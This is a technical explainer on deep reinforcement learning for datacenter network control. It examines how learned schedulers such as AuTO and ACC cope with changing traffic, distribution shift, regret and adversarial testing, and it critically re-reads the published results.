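# Deep reinforcement learning for managing datacenter networks, and how it fails when traffic changes

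## Datacenter networks, learned control and changing traffic

A datacenter network connects servers, often many thousands of them, so that programs running on different machines can exchange data. Because the programs share the network's links and switches, the network needs rules for how fast each server sends, whose data goes first and which links the data travels over. Engineers have mostly written these rules, called heuristics, by hand. Deep reinforcement learning instead produces them by trial and error. A neural network's decisions receive a numerical score based on their results, and training adjusts the network's parameters to raise that score. The resulting function, called a policy, maps what the controller observes to the action it takes.

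A policy may do well on the traffic it trained on and badly on other traffic, and someone who understands how it responds may be able to trigger the bad behaviour on purpose. Judging how serious this is requires some knowledge of how datacenter networks work.

### Servers, switches and flows

Servers stand in racks of several dozen. Each server connects to a leaf switch at the top of its rack, and every leaf switch connects to several larger spine switches that carry traffic between racks. This is a leaf-spine network. Larger networks add a middle layer of switches and are usually called fat trees. To save money, operators often oversubscribe these networks, which means that the servers in a rack can together send more than the links leaving the rack can carry (Ruffy Varga, 2019, *Data-Driven Datacenter Traffic Control*). Forty servers with links of 100 gigabits per second (Gbps) might share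 1,000 Gbps of outgoing capacity, a quarter of what they could use. Trees are the usual design, but Amazon's default for most workloads is now a flat network that joins the leaf switches directly to one another in a partly random pattern. Bernardi, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *RNG*, estimate that this network is 9 to 45 percent cheaper than a fat tree with the same oversubscription.

A flow is one transfer of data between two programs over the network. Ruffy Varga cites measurements in which most flows carry less than 10 kilobytes, while a few long flows consume most of the bandwidth. Short flows, such as database queries, need low delay, and long ones, such as the output of a batch job, need high throughput. The usual performance measure is flow completion time (FCT), the time from the start of a flow to the arrival of its last byte. Operators often look at the slowest one percent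 of flows, because an average hides them.

Several equally good paths connect two racks. Switches commonly choose among them by applying a hash, a fixed scrambling function, to the flow's addresses, so that every packet of a flow takes the same route. Two long flows can land on the same link by chance, and each then gets half of its capacity while other links stand idle. *Ultra Ethernet's Design Principles and Architectural Innovations* (Hoefler, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 64-server network in which the chance of such a collision is one in four for servers in the same group, which have four paths between them, and one in sixteen for servers in different groups.

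When packets reach a switch faster than the outgoing link can take them, they wait in a queue. The delay grows with the queue, and once the buffer is full, the switch drops any more packets that arrive. Round-trip time, the time for a packet to reach its destination and a reply to come back, includes this waiting. *Datacenter Ethernet and RDMA* (Hoefler, Roweth and colleagues, 2023) gives a round-trip time without queueing of only 3.6 microseconds for a three-layer fat tree with 800 Gbps links.

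Such speeds make incast, in which many servers send to one receiver at the same time, hard to control by adjusting sending rates. The same 2023 paper gives an example in which 100 clients each write 10 kibibytes to one storage server. At 800 Gbps, each client needs about 0.1 microseconds to send its data, while the link into the storage server needs about 10 microseconds to carry all of it. The first congestion signal takes a few microseconds to reach the clients, which have all finished sending by then. Adjusting their rates can't help with this burst, so the switch must have enough buffer space to hold it.

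### Signals of congestion

Congestion control is the set of rules by which senders raise or lower their rate in response to signs of congestion. *Data Center TCP (DCTCP)* (Bensley, Thaler and colleagues, 2017) describes the conflicting demands on these rules in a datacenter. A queue should be short so that short flows do not wait, but long enough to keep the link busy for long flows and to absorb an incast burst. Standard TCP, the Internet's main transport protocol, treats a lost packet as its signal of congestion, and by the time packets are lost, the short flows have already waited too long.

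Explicit congestion notification (ECN) gives an earlier signal. A switch marks packets once its queue exceeds a set length, the ECN marking threshold, and the receiver passes the marks back to the sender. DCTCP, a widely deployed heuristic, reacts to the share of marked data. About once per round trip the sender updates an estimate $\alpha$ and, if there was congestion, shrinks its window $W$, the amount of unacknowledged data it may have in the network:

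$$\alpha \leftarrow (1-g)\,\alpha + g\,M, \qquad W \leftarrow W\left(1-\frac{\alpha}{2}\right)$$

$M$ is the fraction of bytes that met congestion during the last round trip, and $g$ is a smoothing weight, set to 1/16 in some implementations. The sender halves its window when $\alpha$ is 1 and cuts it by 5 percent when $\alpha$ is 0.1.

Performance then depends on the threshold. Bensley and colleagues repeat a published suggestion that it should exceed one seventh of the packets a link can carry in one round trip. For a 100 Gbps link, 1,500-byte packets and a round trip of 10 microseconds, that is about 12 packets. The formula doesn't account for the mix of flows, and a fixed threshold that works well for one mix can work badly for another. Learned marking is meant to correct this mismatch. *Characterizing the Impact of Congestion in Modern HPC Interconnects* (2026) describes commercial Huawei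 switches that already adjust the threshold to the workload.

Many datacenters also use remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which network cards read and write the memory of other servers without involving their processors. The common Ethernet version, RoCE, inherited a design that handles lost packets poorly, so operators often combine it with priority flow control (PFC). Under PFC, a switch whose queue passes a limit sends a pause message to its upstream neighbour. The pause stops all traffic in one of eight classes, not just the flow causing the problem. Suppose flows A and B share a link and a traffic class, and B is blocked further along. B's packets fill the buffer, the switch sends a pause, and A stops too, although the rest of its path is clear. Pauses can spread backwards through the network and even lock it up entirely. A badly chosen sending rate may therefore harm flows that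 never cross the congested link.

A controller in such a network may have any of the following resources to divide.

| Resource | Decision | Result of a poor decision |
|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth | How fast each sender transmits | Queues grow, or links stand idle |
| Queue space | At what queue length a switch marks, pauses or drops packets | Short flows wait, or bursts overflow the buffer |
| Priority | Whose packets leave a queue first | Short flows wait behind long ones |
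| Paths | Which of several routes a flow takes | Long flows collide while other links are free |
| Servers | How many machines or processor cores a job gets | Jobs run late, or machines sit unused |

The decisions affect one another. Ruffy Varga gives the example of a routing change that alters how often flows collide, which congestion control then has to compensate for.

### Reinforcement learning as a loop

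Reinforcement learning treats control as a sequence of steps. At step $t$ the controller (the "agent") receives a description of the current state $s_t$, for instance a queue length, a sending rate and the share of marked packets. It takes an action $a_t$, such as raising the rate by a tenth. The network moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$, and the controller receives a reward $r_t$, a number that expresses how good the result was. A typical reward adds up throughput and subtracts a penalty for queue length. Training looks for the policy that maximises the expected discounted return, which Mao (2020), in *Network System Optimization with Reinforcement Learning*, writes as

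$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t} r_t\right]$$

where $T$ is the length of a training episode and the discount factor $\gamma$, normally between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At $\gamma = 0.9$ a reward ten steps away has about a third of the weight of an immediate one. A low $\gamma$ favours grabbing bandwidth now, and a high one makes training take account of the queue that the grab will cause.

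Value-based methods estimate the return from each possible action, and the controller picks the action with the highest estimate. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy's parameters directly to make actions that led to high returns more likely. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network represents the estimates, the policy or both. Training can happen offline, on recorded or simulated traffic before deployment, or online, on live traffic, where failed experiments can affect real users.

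Learning to control a network is harder than learning a board game for two reasons. First, the controller does not choose which jobs start when, so, as Mao points out, a high reward may reflect a good decision or merely an easy stretch of work. Second, the controller usually has only a partial view of the network. In *Reinforcement Learning for Datacenter Congestion Control* (Tessler, Shpigelman and colleagues, 2021), each agent controls one flow and receives that flow's rate and round-trip time, with no information about how many other flows share the path. A doubled round-trip time could come from one competing long flow or from the start of a large incast, and these call for different responses. The policy learns the response that suits whichever cause was common in the training traffic. If the traffic mix later changes, the same observation will have a different likely cause, and the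 policy cannot detect this.

### Four departures from training conditions

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which a policy was trained and those in which it is used. For a network controller, it helps to distinguish four kinds, because a remedy for one can be useless against another.

Traffic can change as new applications arrive, bursts get larger or the balance of short and long flows shifts, but not every change does harm. *When Does Deep RL Beat Calibrated Baselines?* (2026) reports an experiment on allocating computing resources, not network capacity, in which a policy trained on one randomly wandering load ran unchanged on five others. The policy never missed its service target on constant, periodic or steadily rising load, but it recorded 13.7 violations on bursty load and 19.1 on sudden surges.

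A simulator can differ from the real network even when the traffic is identical. Fuhrer, Shpigelman and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in *Implementing Reinforcement Learning Datacenter Congestion Control in NVIDIA NICs* that their simulator does not perfectly model application software, bottlenecks inside the servers or some transport operations. Where the simulator is wrong, the policy learns the wrong consequences of its actions, and training on a wider range of simulated traffic will not correct this.

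Measurements can be late or noisy, so the controller may respond to conditions that no longer hold. Round-trip time measurements are delayed by the queues they measure, because the packet has to wait in them. An ECN mark can get back sooner if the switch applies it as the packet leaves, as the Ultra Ethernet standard requires, but a mark is only a single bit. Busy processors and interrupts in the servers also distort timings. Delays are much longer between datacenters, from milliseconds to hundreds of milliseconds, and *LCMP* (2026) notes that routing decisions based on such late feedback go out of date.

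Finally, an attacker can manipulate the controller deliberately. Chen, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *CCLab*, distinguish tampering with the signals a congestion controller receives from tampering with the network conditions themselves. An attacker can search for a combination of conditions that would occur by chance once a year, then produce it every second, so good average performance on ordinary traffic is weak evidence of safety against attack. Chen and colleagues ran adversarial tests, which are deliberate searches for conditions under which a controller does badly, on both learned and handwritten congestion controllers. Both kinds lost performance, but the learned ones were generally more robust.

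In *Cloud Systems Management with Efficient and Robust Online Learning* (2024), Qiu reports from a collaboration with IBM that machine-learning models for managing cloud systems failed or underperformed when the real environment violated their assumptions.

### How errors compound

An image classifier that mislabels one photograph has no influence on the next photograph. A network controller does influence what comes next. Its action changes the queue, the queue changes the next observation, and the next action depends on that observation. For a link of capacity $C$ that receives traffic at rate $x_t$ during an interval of length $\Delta$, the queue $q$ follows

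$$q_{t+1} = \max\bigl(0,\; q_t + (x_t - C)\,\Delta\bigr)$$

as long as the buffer does not overflow. Take a 100 Gbps link, intervals of 10 microseconds and a round trip of 10 microseconds when the queue is empty. A policy misjudges an unfamiliar burst and lets 110 Gbps through. After one interval 12.5 kilobytes are waiting, which adds 1 microsecond of delay and is harmless. If the policy keeps making the same mistake, after ten intervals the queue holds 125 kilobytes and the round trip has doubled to 20 microseconds. Now the controller is also working with older information than it had at the start. If queues in training never grew beyond, say, 60 kilobytes, it has moved into territory where nothing constrained what the neural network does.

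The loop can also correct errors, as it does when a sensible controller reduces the rate in response to a growing queue. Whether it does depends on whether the policy's actions in unfamiliar states lead back towards familiar ones or further away, and the policy's score on familiar traffic does little to predict this.

Testing gets harder for the same reason, because a test has to cover sequences of conditions rather than single snapshots. In *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*, Hè, Jin and Apostolaki (2026) observe that the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with the number of steps. With ten possible load levels at each step, there are $10^{20}$ possible sequences of twenty steps.

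### Regret

Whether a policy's low throughput counts as a failure depends on what was possible under the same conditions. Suppose a policy delivers only 3 Gbps under two different sets of conditions, so a table of its own performance shows the same result for both. In the first, the best available heuristic delivers 3.2 Gbps, so the network was in a bad state and the policy lost about 6 percent. In the second, the best heuristic delivers 9 Gbps, so the policy lost two thirds of the attainable throughput.

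Regret is the gap between what a controller achieves and the best achievable under the same conditions. Hè and colleagues write it, for a policy $\pi$ and a scenario $e$ (a sequence of network conditions), as

$$R(e) = J(\pi_e^{*}; e) - J(\pi; e)$$

where $J$ is the expected total reward and $\pi_e^{*}$ is the best policy for that scenario within some reference class. In the invented cases above, with throughput as the reward, regret is 0.2 Gbps in one and 6 Gbps in the other. A search for the lowest reward tends to end in conditions where every controller fails, which is why Hè and colleagues make regret the objective of their search tool, REGUARD.

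The definition is hard to apply because nobody knows the best achievable performance in a complicated network, so researchers substitute the best of several known heuristics. If all of those heuristics perform poorly in some scenario, the measured gap understates the true one, and a learned policy can appear faultless while leaving much capacity unused. The comparison also ignores whatever the reward leaves out. For example, a policy that delivers 3 Gbps with an almost empty queue might be the right choice for a network full of short flows, but it would have high regret if regret were computed from throughput alone.

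### What carries over from the Internet

Much of the research on learned network control and its failures concerns the public Internet. The control loop is the same as in datacenters, errors compound in the same way, and the methods for finding failures can be used in datacenters with little change, but the measured sizes of the failures may be different there.

The most obvious difference between Internet and datacenter networks is how quickly a controller must act. On an Internet path with a round trip of 50 milliseconds, a neural network that needs a millisecond per decision is fast enough. Fuhrer and colleagues put the round trip in a modern RDMA datacenter at 1 to 2 microseconds, so a millisecond there spans at least 500 round trips. A datacenter policy may therefore have to be much simpler than one that did well in an Internet study. The number of competing flows can also differ. Aurora,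 a well-known learned congestion controller, was developed in work on a single flow over a noisy connection. Tessler and colleagues applied its training method to datacenter tasks with many simultaneous flows, and it failed to control congestion in each of their four benchmark categories.

Unlike the Internet, a datacenter network has a single operator who controls all of it. The specification for DCTCP, for example, forbids its use on the public Internet without extra measures, partly because it does not share a network well with conventional TCP, but an operator who configures every server and switch can keep the two apart. The operator can also collect detailed measurements centrally and give every machine a fallback, a trusted heuristic that takes over when the learned policy looks unreliable.

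Researchers disagree about whether learning has more or less to offer in datacenters than elsewhere. Mao counts datacenters among the homogeneous environments that engineers can model fairly accurately, which lets them design strong heuristics such as DCTCP. He sees more potential for learning where conditions vary widely. Ruffy Varga stresses how much workloads differ from one datacenter to the next and doubts that any general handwritten rule will be optimal. They can both be right, since the hardware may be uniform while the applications are not. But Mao's point implies that a learned policy has to beat a stronger baseline (the controller it is compared against) in a datacenter than on the Internet. Central control also adds a risk, because an operator who puts one policy on every server also spreads any flaw in it to all of them.

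## AuTO: learned scheduling of flows

Flow scheduling decides whose packets go first when several flows need the same link. Finishing short flows before long ones lowers the average flow completion time (FCT), and on a single link no other order gives a lower average. Chen, Lingys and colleagues (2018), a group in Hong Kong, made an early attempt to automate these decisions with deep reinforcement learning. Their scheduler, *AuTO*, learns from the completion times it produces.

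The AuTO paper first measures how quickly a learned scheduler could respond. One server ran a small neural network with a single hidden layer, and another sent it descriptions of 1,000 flows per second. With all three software frameworks tested, a decision took more than 60 ms to come back. A 1 Gbps link carries 7.5 MB in that time. The paper reports that 99.99 percent of flows in a web-search trace and 95.13 percent in a data-mining trace are smaller than this, so nearly every decision would arrive after its flow had finished.

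The first of these percentages looks too high. *Information-Agnostic Flow Scheduling for Commodity Data Centers* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2015) also uses a web-search workload, in which about 3 percent of flows are larger than 10 MB. The obstacle exists with either figure, and faster links make it worse, since a 10 Gbps link can carry 75 MB in 60 ms.

### Dividing the work

AuTO lets the servers that send short flows schedule them. It uses the queues from PIAS, a heuristic that Bai and colleagues designed. Each switch port has several queues, four in most of AuTO's tests, and always serves the highest-priority queue that has packets waiting. A new flow starts in the top queue. Once it has sent more bytes than the first demotion threshold, the server tags its remaining packets for the second queue, and each later threshold moves the flow down another queue. Short flows therefore finish in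 the high-priority queues, before they can drop to the bottom with the long flows.

The server only has to count the bytes a flow has sent so far. This is useful because the total size of a flow is often unknown in advance. A database, for instance, may start sending a query's results before it has computed all of them.

A central server runs two learning agents. The first sets the demotion thresholds. The second picks a priority, a rate limit and a path for each flow that has reached the lowest queue, because such flows usually last long enough to benefit from a slow decision. The last threshold set by the first agent determines which flows the second agent handles. Hashing chooses the paths for short flows, and DCTCP sets their sending rates.

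### When thresholds and traffic don't match

Suppose the top queue has a threshold of 100 KB and most flows are 80 KB, so they finish in the top queue. Then an application changes and the usual size rises to 120 KB. Each 120 KB flow now sends its last 20 KB in a lower queue, alongside the long flows.

On a 1 Gbps link, 120 KB takes about 1 ms to send. If 500 KB of packets from long flows are already waiting in the lower queue, the last 20 KB wait another 4 ms, and the flow takes 5 ms instead of 1 because it is complete only when its last byte arrives. A very high threshold causes the opposite problem, because at 1 MB every long flow would send its first 8 ms of data in the queue meant for short flows.

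Bai and colleagues measured both errors on a small gigabit network where 20 KB flows competed with 10 MB flows. A threshold of 20 KB gave the short flows ideal completion times, while thresholds of 10 KB and 1 MB slowed them. ECN marking clearly reduced the slowdown because it keeps the queue of long-flow packets short. If marking held the queue in the example above near 30 KB, the marking threshold on their main testbed, the queue would add only about 0.24 ms of delay.

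They also scheduled web-search traffic with thresholds computed for data mining. Flows between 100 KB and 10 MB did worse than under plain DCTCP when ECN was off, but about as well or better when it was on. Chen and colleagues, citing PIAS, put the loss from mismatched thresholds at up to 38.46 percent and use it to argue for learning. But AuTO runs on top of DCTCP, which uses ECN, so its loss may be considerably smaller.

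### How the thresholds are learned

Good thresholds can also come from a formula. With $K$ queues, Chen and colleagues bound the average FCT by

$$T = \sum_{l=1}^{K} g_l \sum_{m=1}^{l} T_m$$

where $g_l$ is the share of flows that finish in queue $l$ and $T_m$ is the average delay in queue $m$. A flow that finishes in the third queue incurs the delays of the first three. Raising a threshold lets more flows finish higher up, but it makes the upper queue busier, and the lower queues get only the capacity that the upper ones leave idle. If the top queue is busy 60 percent of the time, the second has 40 percent of the link to work with. The best thresholds therefore depend on both the distribution of flow sizes and the load, and they go out of date when either changes.

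AuTO learns its thresholds from measured completion times instead. It uses the deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) algorithm, which is better suited to choosing real numbers, such as a threshold in bytes, than to choosing from a short list. DDPG trains two neural networks together. The actor, $\mu$, is the policy. It takes a list of recently finished flows and outputs thresholds. The critic, $Q$, takes the same list and a set of thresholds, and estimates the return that will follow.

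Each experience goes into a buffer as a state $s$, the thresholds $a$, the reward $r$ and the next state $s'$. Training draws random batches from the buffer and moves the critic's estimate $Q(s,a)$ towards the target

$$y = r + \gamma\, Q'\bigl(s', \mu'(s')\bigr)$$

which is the reward just received plus the discounted estimate of what comes later. $Q'$ and $\mu'$ are copies of the two networks that change slowly, so that the target doesn't jump every time the critic changes. The actor's parameters $\theta$ then move in the direction

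$$\nabla_{\theta} J \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_a Q(s_i,a)\Big|_{a=\mu(s_i)}\; \nabla_{\theta}\,\mu(s_i)$$

where $N$ is the batch size. If the critic's estimate would rise with a larger first threshold, the actor changes so that it outputs a larger one in similar states.

This makes the actor dependent on the critic. When traffic shifts from web search to data mining, the buffer is still full of web-search experience, so the critic extrapolates its estimates for the new traffic until enough new experience arrives.

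The threshold agent's reward compares the average FCT in the previous step with that in the current one:

$$r_t = \frac{T_{t-1}}{T_t}$$

A value above 1 means flows are finishing faster than before. The long-flow agent has a similar reward, which is the average throughput of the flows that finished in this step divided by the average for the previous step. A flow's throughput is its size divided by its FCT. Chen and colleagues cap this reward to speed up training. The long-flow agent learns with a simpler policy-gradient method.

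Both rewards measure change, so they can credit the agent for an easy stretch of work, a problem Mao pointed out. If a batch of long transfers ends and the average FCT falls from 10 ms to 5 ms, the threshold agent's reward is 2 whatever thresholds it chose. Taken literally, the ratio can also give an unstable network a higher average reward than a consistently faster one. A network that alternates between 5 ms and 10 ms earns 2 and 0.5 in turn, an average of 1.25, while a network that stays at 5 ms earns 1. Chen and colleagues also mention negative rewards, which a ratio of two completion times can't produce, so their software presumably used a modified formula.

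### Results on stable traffic

Chen and colleagues say their testbed had 32 servers, but the details they give account for only 16, of which 15 generated traffic and one ran the agents. Meng, Wang and colleagues, who later rebuilt AuTO, also give the number as 16 in *Interpreting Deep Learning-Based Networking Systems* (2019). Each traffic server had three 1 Gbps connections to the same switch, giving every pair of servers three paths.

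Chen and colleagues compared AuTO with two heuristics, each with four priority levels. Shortest-job-first receives the size of every flow at the start and assigns priorities by size. Least-attained-service lowers a flow's priority as it sends more bytes, as AuTO does. Both heuristics need thresholds. Unless they specify otherwise, Chen and colleagues computed these for a flow-size distribution they call "DCTCP" at 80 percent load. On stable traffic, AuTO trained for eight hours and then ran for another hour.

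| Traffic | Thresholds of the heuristics | AuTO's average FCT |
|---|---|---|
| Web search, constant 80% load | Default | Up to 48.14% lower |
| Data mining, constant 80% load | Default | Similar |
| Four groups of servers, each with its own constant traffic | Computed separately for each group | 27.95% lower than shortest-job-first, 37.20% lower than least-attained-service |
| Size distribution and load change every hour | Fixed | 8.71% lower than shortest-job-first in the last hour |

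Chen and colleagues attribute the largest gain, 48.14 percent, to the long-flow agent, which can change the priority of long flows so that they don't starve. It can also move long flows to less crowded paths, which neither heuristic does. Better thresholds probably contributed little. Bai and colleagues take their web-search workload from the original DCTCP paper, so the default thresholds were most likely already right for that traffic. When Chen and colleagues compared the learned thresholds directly with an optimiser's, completion times were about the same. For web search, the last learned threshold was 64 packets and the optimiser's was 87, but the difference had no significant effect on performance.

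Some of the gain didn't require learning. Training lowered the average FCT on web-search traffic by 18.31 percent. If that percentage and the 48.14 percent refer to the same runs, AuTO's average FCT was already about 37 percent lower than the weaker heuristic's before training, because of how AuTO divides the work. On data-mining traffic, which consists mostly of short flows, training lowered the average by 4.12 percent. AuTO and the heuristics performed almost the same on incast traffic, which Chen and colleagues examined separately and credit DCTCP with handling.

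The experiment with four groups of servers is stronger evidence for AuTO because each heuristic had thresholds computed for each group, although each group's traffic was constant. In this experiment, AuTO also lowered the 99th-percentile flow completion time (FCT), by 11.98 percent compared with shortest-job-first and 19.78 percent compared with least-attained-service.

### Did AuTO adapt?

To test AuTO on changing traffic, Chen and colleagues picked a load (60, 70 or 80 percent) and one of the two flow size distributions every hour for eight hours, never using the same pair twice in a row. In the last hour, AuTO's average flow completion time (FCT) was 8.71 percent lower than that of shortest-job-first, and its 99th-percentile FCT was 9.18 percent lower. They conclude that AuTO adapts to traffic that varies over time.

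By the last hour, the agents had probably trained on both traffic distributions and all three loads, since training continued throughout and no distribution was reserved for testing. Two distributions and three loads make six combinations, so at least two of the eight hours repeated an earlier one. The result is evidence that continued training can cope with a small set of recurring conditions, each lasting an hour. It provides little evidence of how a trained policy would handle a new distribution or a change that lasts ten seconds.

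The heuristics kept the same thresholds for all eight hours. In the hours when the traffic matched those thresholds, they beat AuTO on both average and 99th-percentile FCT. AuTO's advantage in the last hour therefore comes partly from the mismatch between the heuristics' thresholds and the traffic, and its size depends on that hour's traffic. Weak baselines like these are common in research on learned resource management.

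Chen and colleagues defend the fixed thresholds by saying that operators need weeks of measurements to compute new ones, but they also say that once a heuristic exists, computing its parameters usually takes minutes or hours. Later work suggests that the measurements needn't take weeks either. In *An Adaptable and Agnostic Flow Scheduling Approach for Data Center Networks*, Gutiérrez, Botero and Branch (2022) have each switch record the sizes of recently finished flows and set its thresholds to percentiles of that list. In their example, the switch does this every 100 ms, using data from the last 500 ms. When flows grow from 80 KB to 120 KB, a suitably chosen percentile grows with them, without any training.

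In simulation, this scheme lowered the average FCT of short flows by 16.9 to 45.2 percent compared with the best non-adaptive alternative. On very mixed traffic, the improvement was at most 5 percent. The scheme also needs programmable switches, which most datacenters didn't have when Gutiérrez and colleagues wrote. Even so, it would have been a stronger baseline for AuTO than fixed thresholds.

AuTO's completion times fell steadily over eight hours of traffic. Chen and colleagues took this as a sign of learning, but a lighter load would also shorten completion times. Running a frozen copy of the policy on the same traffic would have shown whether the fall came from learning or from a lighter load.

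### What a full input hides

AuTO's neural networks take inputs of a fixed size, so in each reporting period a server sends the central agents a list with room for 11 active long flows, 10 finished long flows and 100 finished short flows, with zeros in any unused places. These limits are meant to be upper bounds. Chen and colleagues could easily guarantee that because they controlled the traffic generator, but an operator can't.

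The agent's input lists at most 100 finished short flows per period. If a surge makes 300 finish, the list is just as full as it would be with 100, so the input stops reflecting the load when the load is changing most. A nearly idle network is also a problem, because its inputs are mostly zeros and the experiments never went below 60 percent load.

Larger inputs slow the central server, which normally responded within 10 ms on average. Enlarging the input to hold 1,000 finished short flows increased the response time only slightly. Enlarging it to hold 1,000 active and 1,000 finished long flows raised the long-flow agent's average to 81.82 ms, longer than the delay that had made direct control impractical. Long flows can tolerate some of this delay, but it still means that decisions are based on older information about the traffic.

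The lists also contain each flow's network addresses and port numbers. A policy could learn that a particular server tends to send long flows, and this would stop being true when the operator moved that server's job elsewhere. None of the experiments isolates that effect.

### What followed

Some later work tried to speed up AuTO's decisions. Meng and colleagues rebuilt AuTO, measured 62 ms per decision, and converted its neural network into a decision tree, which works through a series of simple comparisons. They recorded the neural network's decisions as it scheduled traffic and trained the tree to imitate them, with extra weight on situations where a wrong choice does the most harm. The tree was 26.8 times faster and performed within 2 percent of the original. On a programmable network card, a decision took 9.37 microseconds.

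With faster decisions, individual scheduling could cover 33 percent more flows and 46 percent more bytes in the data-mining trace. The average FCT improved by only 1.5 percent on one trace and 4.4 percent on the other. The tree also loses the continued training that AuTO's claim to adapt depends on, because it is a frozen copy.

*LiteFlow* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2022) is designed to make decisions quickly and still adapt. It runs a simplified copy of the neural network in the operating system's kernel, close to the code that handles packets. The full network keeps training outside the kernel, and LiteFlow occasionally replaces the copy with a newer one. In a test with a different scheduling network from AuTO's, long flows finished 33.7 percent faster than when the network ran entirely outside the kernel. Simplified networks that could not adapt lost more than 30 percent of their performance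 in the paper's experiments. LiteFlow sends data for retraining in batches, on the assumption that network characteristics don't change within a second, which may not hold during short bursts of traffic.

ACC, a system that learns ECN marking thresholds, places its agents at the switches instead of on a central server. *AllReduce Scheduling with Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies a two-level design to AllReduce, the operation in which machines training an AI model together combine their results. An upper agent chooses groups of routes, and a lower agent schedules flows over them. The upper agent receives the list of remaining transfers, so upcoming traffic is much less uncertain than in AuTO.

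By 2026 there was also a serious case for tuning such settings without reinforcement learning. *Prediction-Guided Control in Data Center Networks* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents Polyphony, a central controller that adjusts queue weights, ECN marking thresholds and initial sending windows for three classes of traffic. Polyphony predicts the effect of a change with a fast model of the network, corrects the prediction using the errors it has measured, and favours settings close to the best one it has found. On a testbed with four traffic machines, it met the strictest delay targets in 9.5 minutes, and it was stable again within 15 minutes after large workload changes.

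SelfTune is a reinforcement-learning tuner that tries a setting and receives a single reward for it. It made little progress in an hour and showed no clear adaptation when the workload changed. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to noise, because the delay of the slowest one percent of flows varies so much by chance over a few minutes that the reward barely indicates which setting was better. AuTO's agents receive much more detailed inputs, but they also learn from completion times over short periods.

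The comparison put SelfTune at a disadvantage. It normally works in rounds of an hour or more, but here it waited two minutes before computing each reward. That gave it at most 30 rounds in an hour to tune nine parameters, while AuTO trained for eight hours. Polyphony had an advantage because its prediction model was trained on the same testbed with traces from Meta's datacenters, and the test traffic came from the same collection of traces. Polyphony failed to meet the strictest target for one traffic class within the hour when it used a slower model, whose predictions were off by 62 percent on average, compared with about 18 percent for the better model. Traffic unlike the training traces could also make the better model less accurate, and Zhao and colleagues did not test how well Polyphony's corrections would compensate.

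## ACC: learned congestion marking in production switches

AuTO ran its agents on a central server that took about 10 ms to respond, which limited it to long flows and slowly changing thresholds. A controller inside a switch can act much sooner, because it reads the queue directly and its decisions apply to the next packet. *ACC* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes such a controller, which researchers at Huawei and Nanjing University built to set ECN marking thresholds. It ran in production datacenters for a year.

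### No single threshold suits all traffic

The switches that ACC controls use three settings instead of a single threshold. They mark packets at random, with a probability that depends on the queue length $q$:

$$p(q)=\begin{cases}0 & q\le K_{\min}\\[2pt] P_{\max}\,\dfrac{q-K_{\min}}{K_{\max}-K_{\min}} & K_{\min}<q\le K_{\max}\\[2pt] 1 & q>K_{\max}\end{cases}$$

A switch with a 100 KB queue marks about 4 percent of packets when $K_{\min}$ is 20 KB, $K_{\max}$ is 1 MB and $P_{\max}$ is 50 percent. Most RDMA senders respond to the marks with DCQCN, a congestion control scheme that network cards implement in hardware.

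Yan and colleagues looked for the best threshold on a small network of 24 servers with 25 Gbps links. When 8 servers each sent 32 flows to one receiver, a threshold of 500 KB gave high throughput with the shortest queue. When 15 servers each sent 8 flows, the best threshold was 50 KB. At 25 Gbps, a 500 KB queue takes 160 microseconds to drain and a 50 KB queue takes 16, so the higher threshold would add much needless delay in the second case. The number of senders is a poor guide to the best threshold here, since the pattern with more senders needed the lower one.

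The best thresholds also differ between realistic workloads. Of three published settings, $K_{\min}$ = 5 KB and $K_{\max}$ = 200 KB gave the lowest average FCT on web-search traffic, while 100 KB and 400 KB did best on data-mining traffic. These two settings, 5/200 and 100/400 for short, are also the main baselines in the ACC experiments. The operators' own traffic changes too, from short database transactions by day to large analytical jobs at night. Operators need weeks or months to tune a network by hand, so they tend to choose cautious settings and keep utilisation low.

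*PARALEON* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured how much tuning can matter for AI training. In a test on 16 machines with eight NVIDIA H100 processors each, every processor exchanged data with every other. Settings chosen by experts gave 2.7 to 5.7 times the bandwidth of NVIDIA's defaults. The experts changed settings on the network cards as well as the marking thresholds, so how much of the gain came from the thresholds is unknown.

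### How ACC chooses a setting

ACC puts an agent on each switch, and each agent uses only its own switch's measurements. A central controller would have had a full view of the network, but sending it the measurements would have taken too much bandwidth. With 1,000 switches, 48 ports per switch and two RDMA queues per port, collecting four measurements per queue every 100 microseconds takes 476 Gbps.

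At each step the agent reads a queue's length, the rate at which data leave it, the rate at which marked data leave it, and its current marking setting. It also uses these four values from the two previous steps, for 12 inputs in total. A step lasts about ten round-trip times, because DCQCN needs a few round trips to respond to a new setting and a faster agent would interfere with it.

The agent then chooses $K_{\min}$, $K_{\max}$ and $P_{\max}$ from fixed sets of values. $K_{\min}$ has ten possible values, doubling from 20 KB to about 10 MB, which gives fine control over short queues, where most congestion happens. $K_{\max}$ can be 1, 2, 5 or 10 MB, and $P_{\max}$ can be 1 percent or any multiple of 5 percent. $K_{\min}$ may not exceed $K_{\max}$, which leaves between 600 and 700 combinations.

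To rank these combinations, ACC uses double Q-learning, a value-based method in which a neural network with parameters $\theta$ estimates the return $Q(s,a)$ of each setting $a$ in state $s$. As in AuTO, training replays past experience from a buffer and computes its targets with a slowly changing copy of the network, whose parameters are $\theta'$. Ordinary Q-learning uses the copy's highest estimate for the next state as part of the target. This makes targets too high, because the highest of many noisy estimates is often the one with the largest positive error. Suppose two settings are both worth 5 and the copy puts them at 4 and 6. The maximum is 6. Double Q-learning has the current network pick the setting and the copy evaluate it:

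$$y = r + \gamma\, Q\bigl(s',\ \arg\max_{a} Q(s',a;\theta);\ \theta'\bigr)$$

If the two networks' errors were independent, the current network would pick each setting half the time and the target would average 5. But the copy is an older version of the same network, so their errors are related, and the method reduces the error in the target without removing it. This error matters most for settings the agent has rarely tried, which are often the ones it needs when traffic changes.

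Every few seconds, each switch exchanges some of its experience with a global memory, so a switch that has never handled an incast can learn from one that has. The same exchange would also spread manipulated experience from one switch to the rest.

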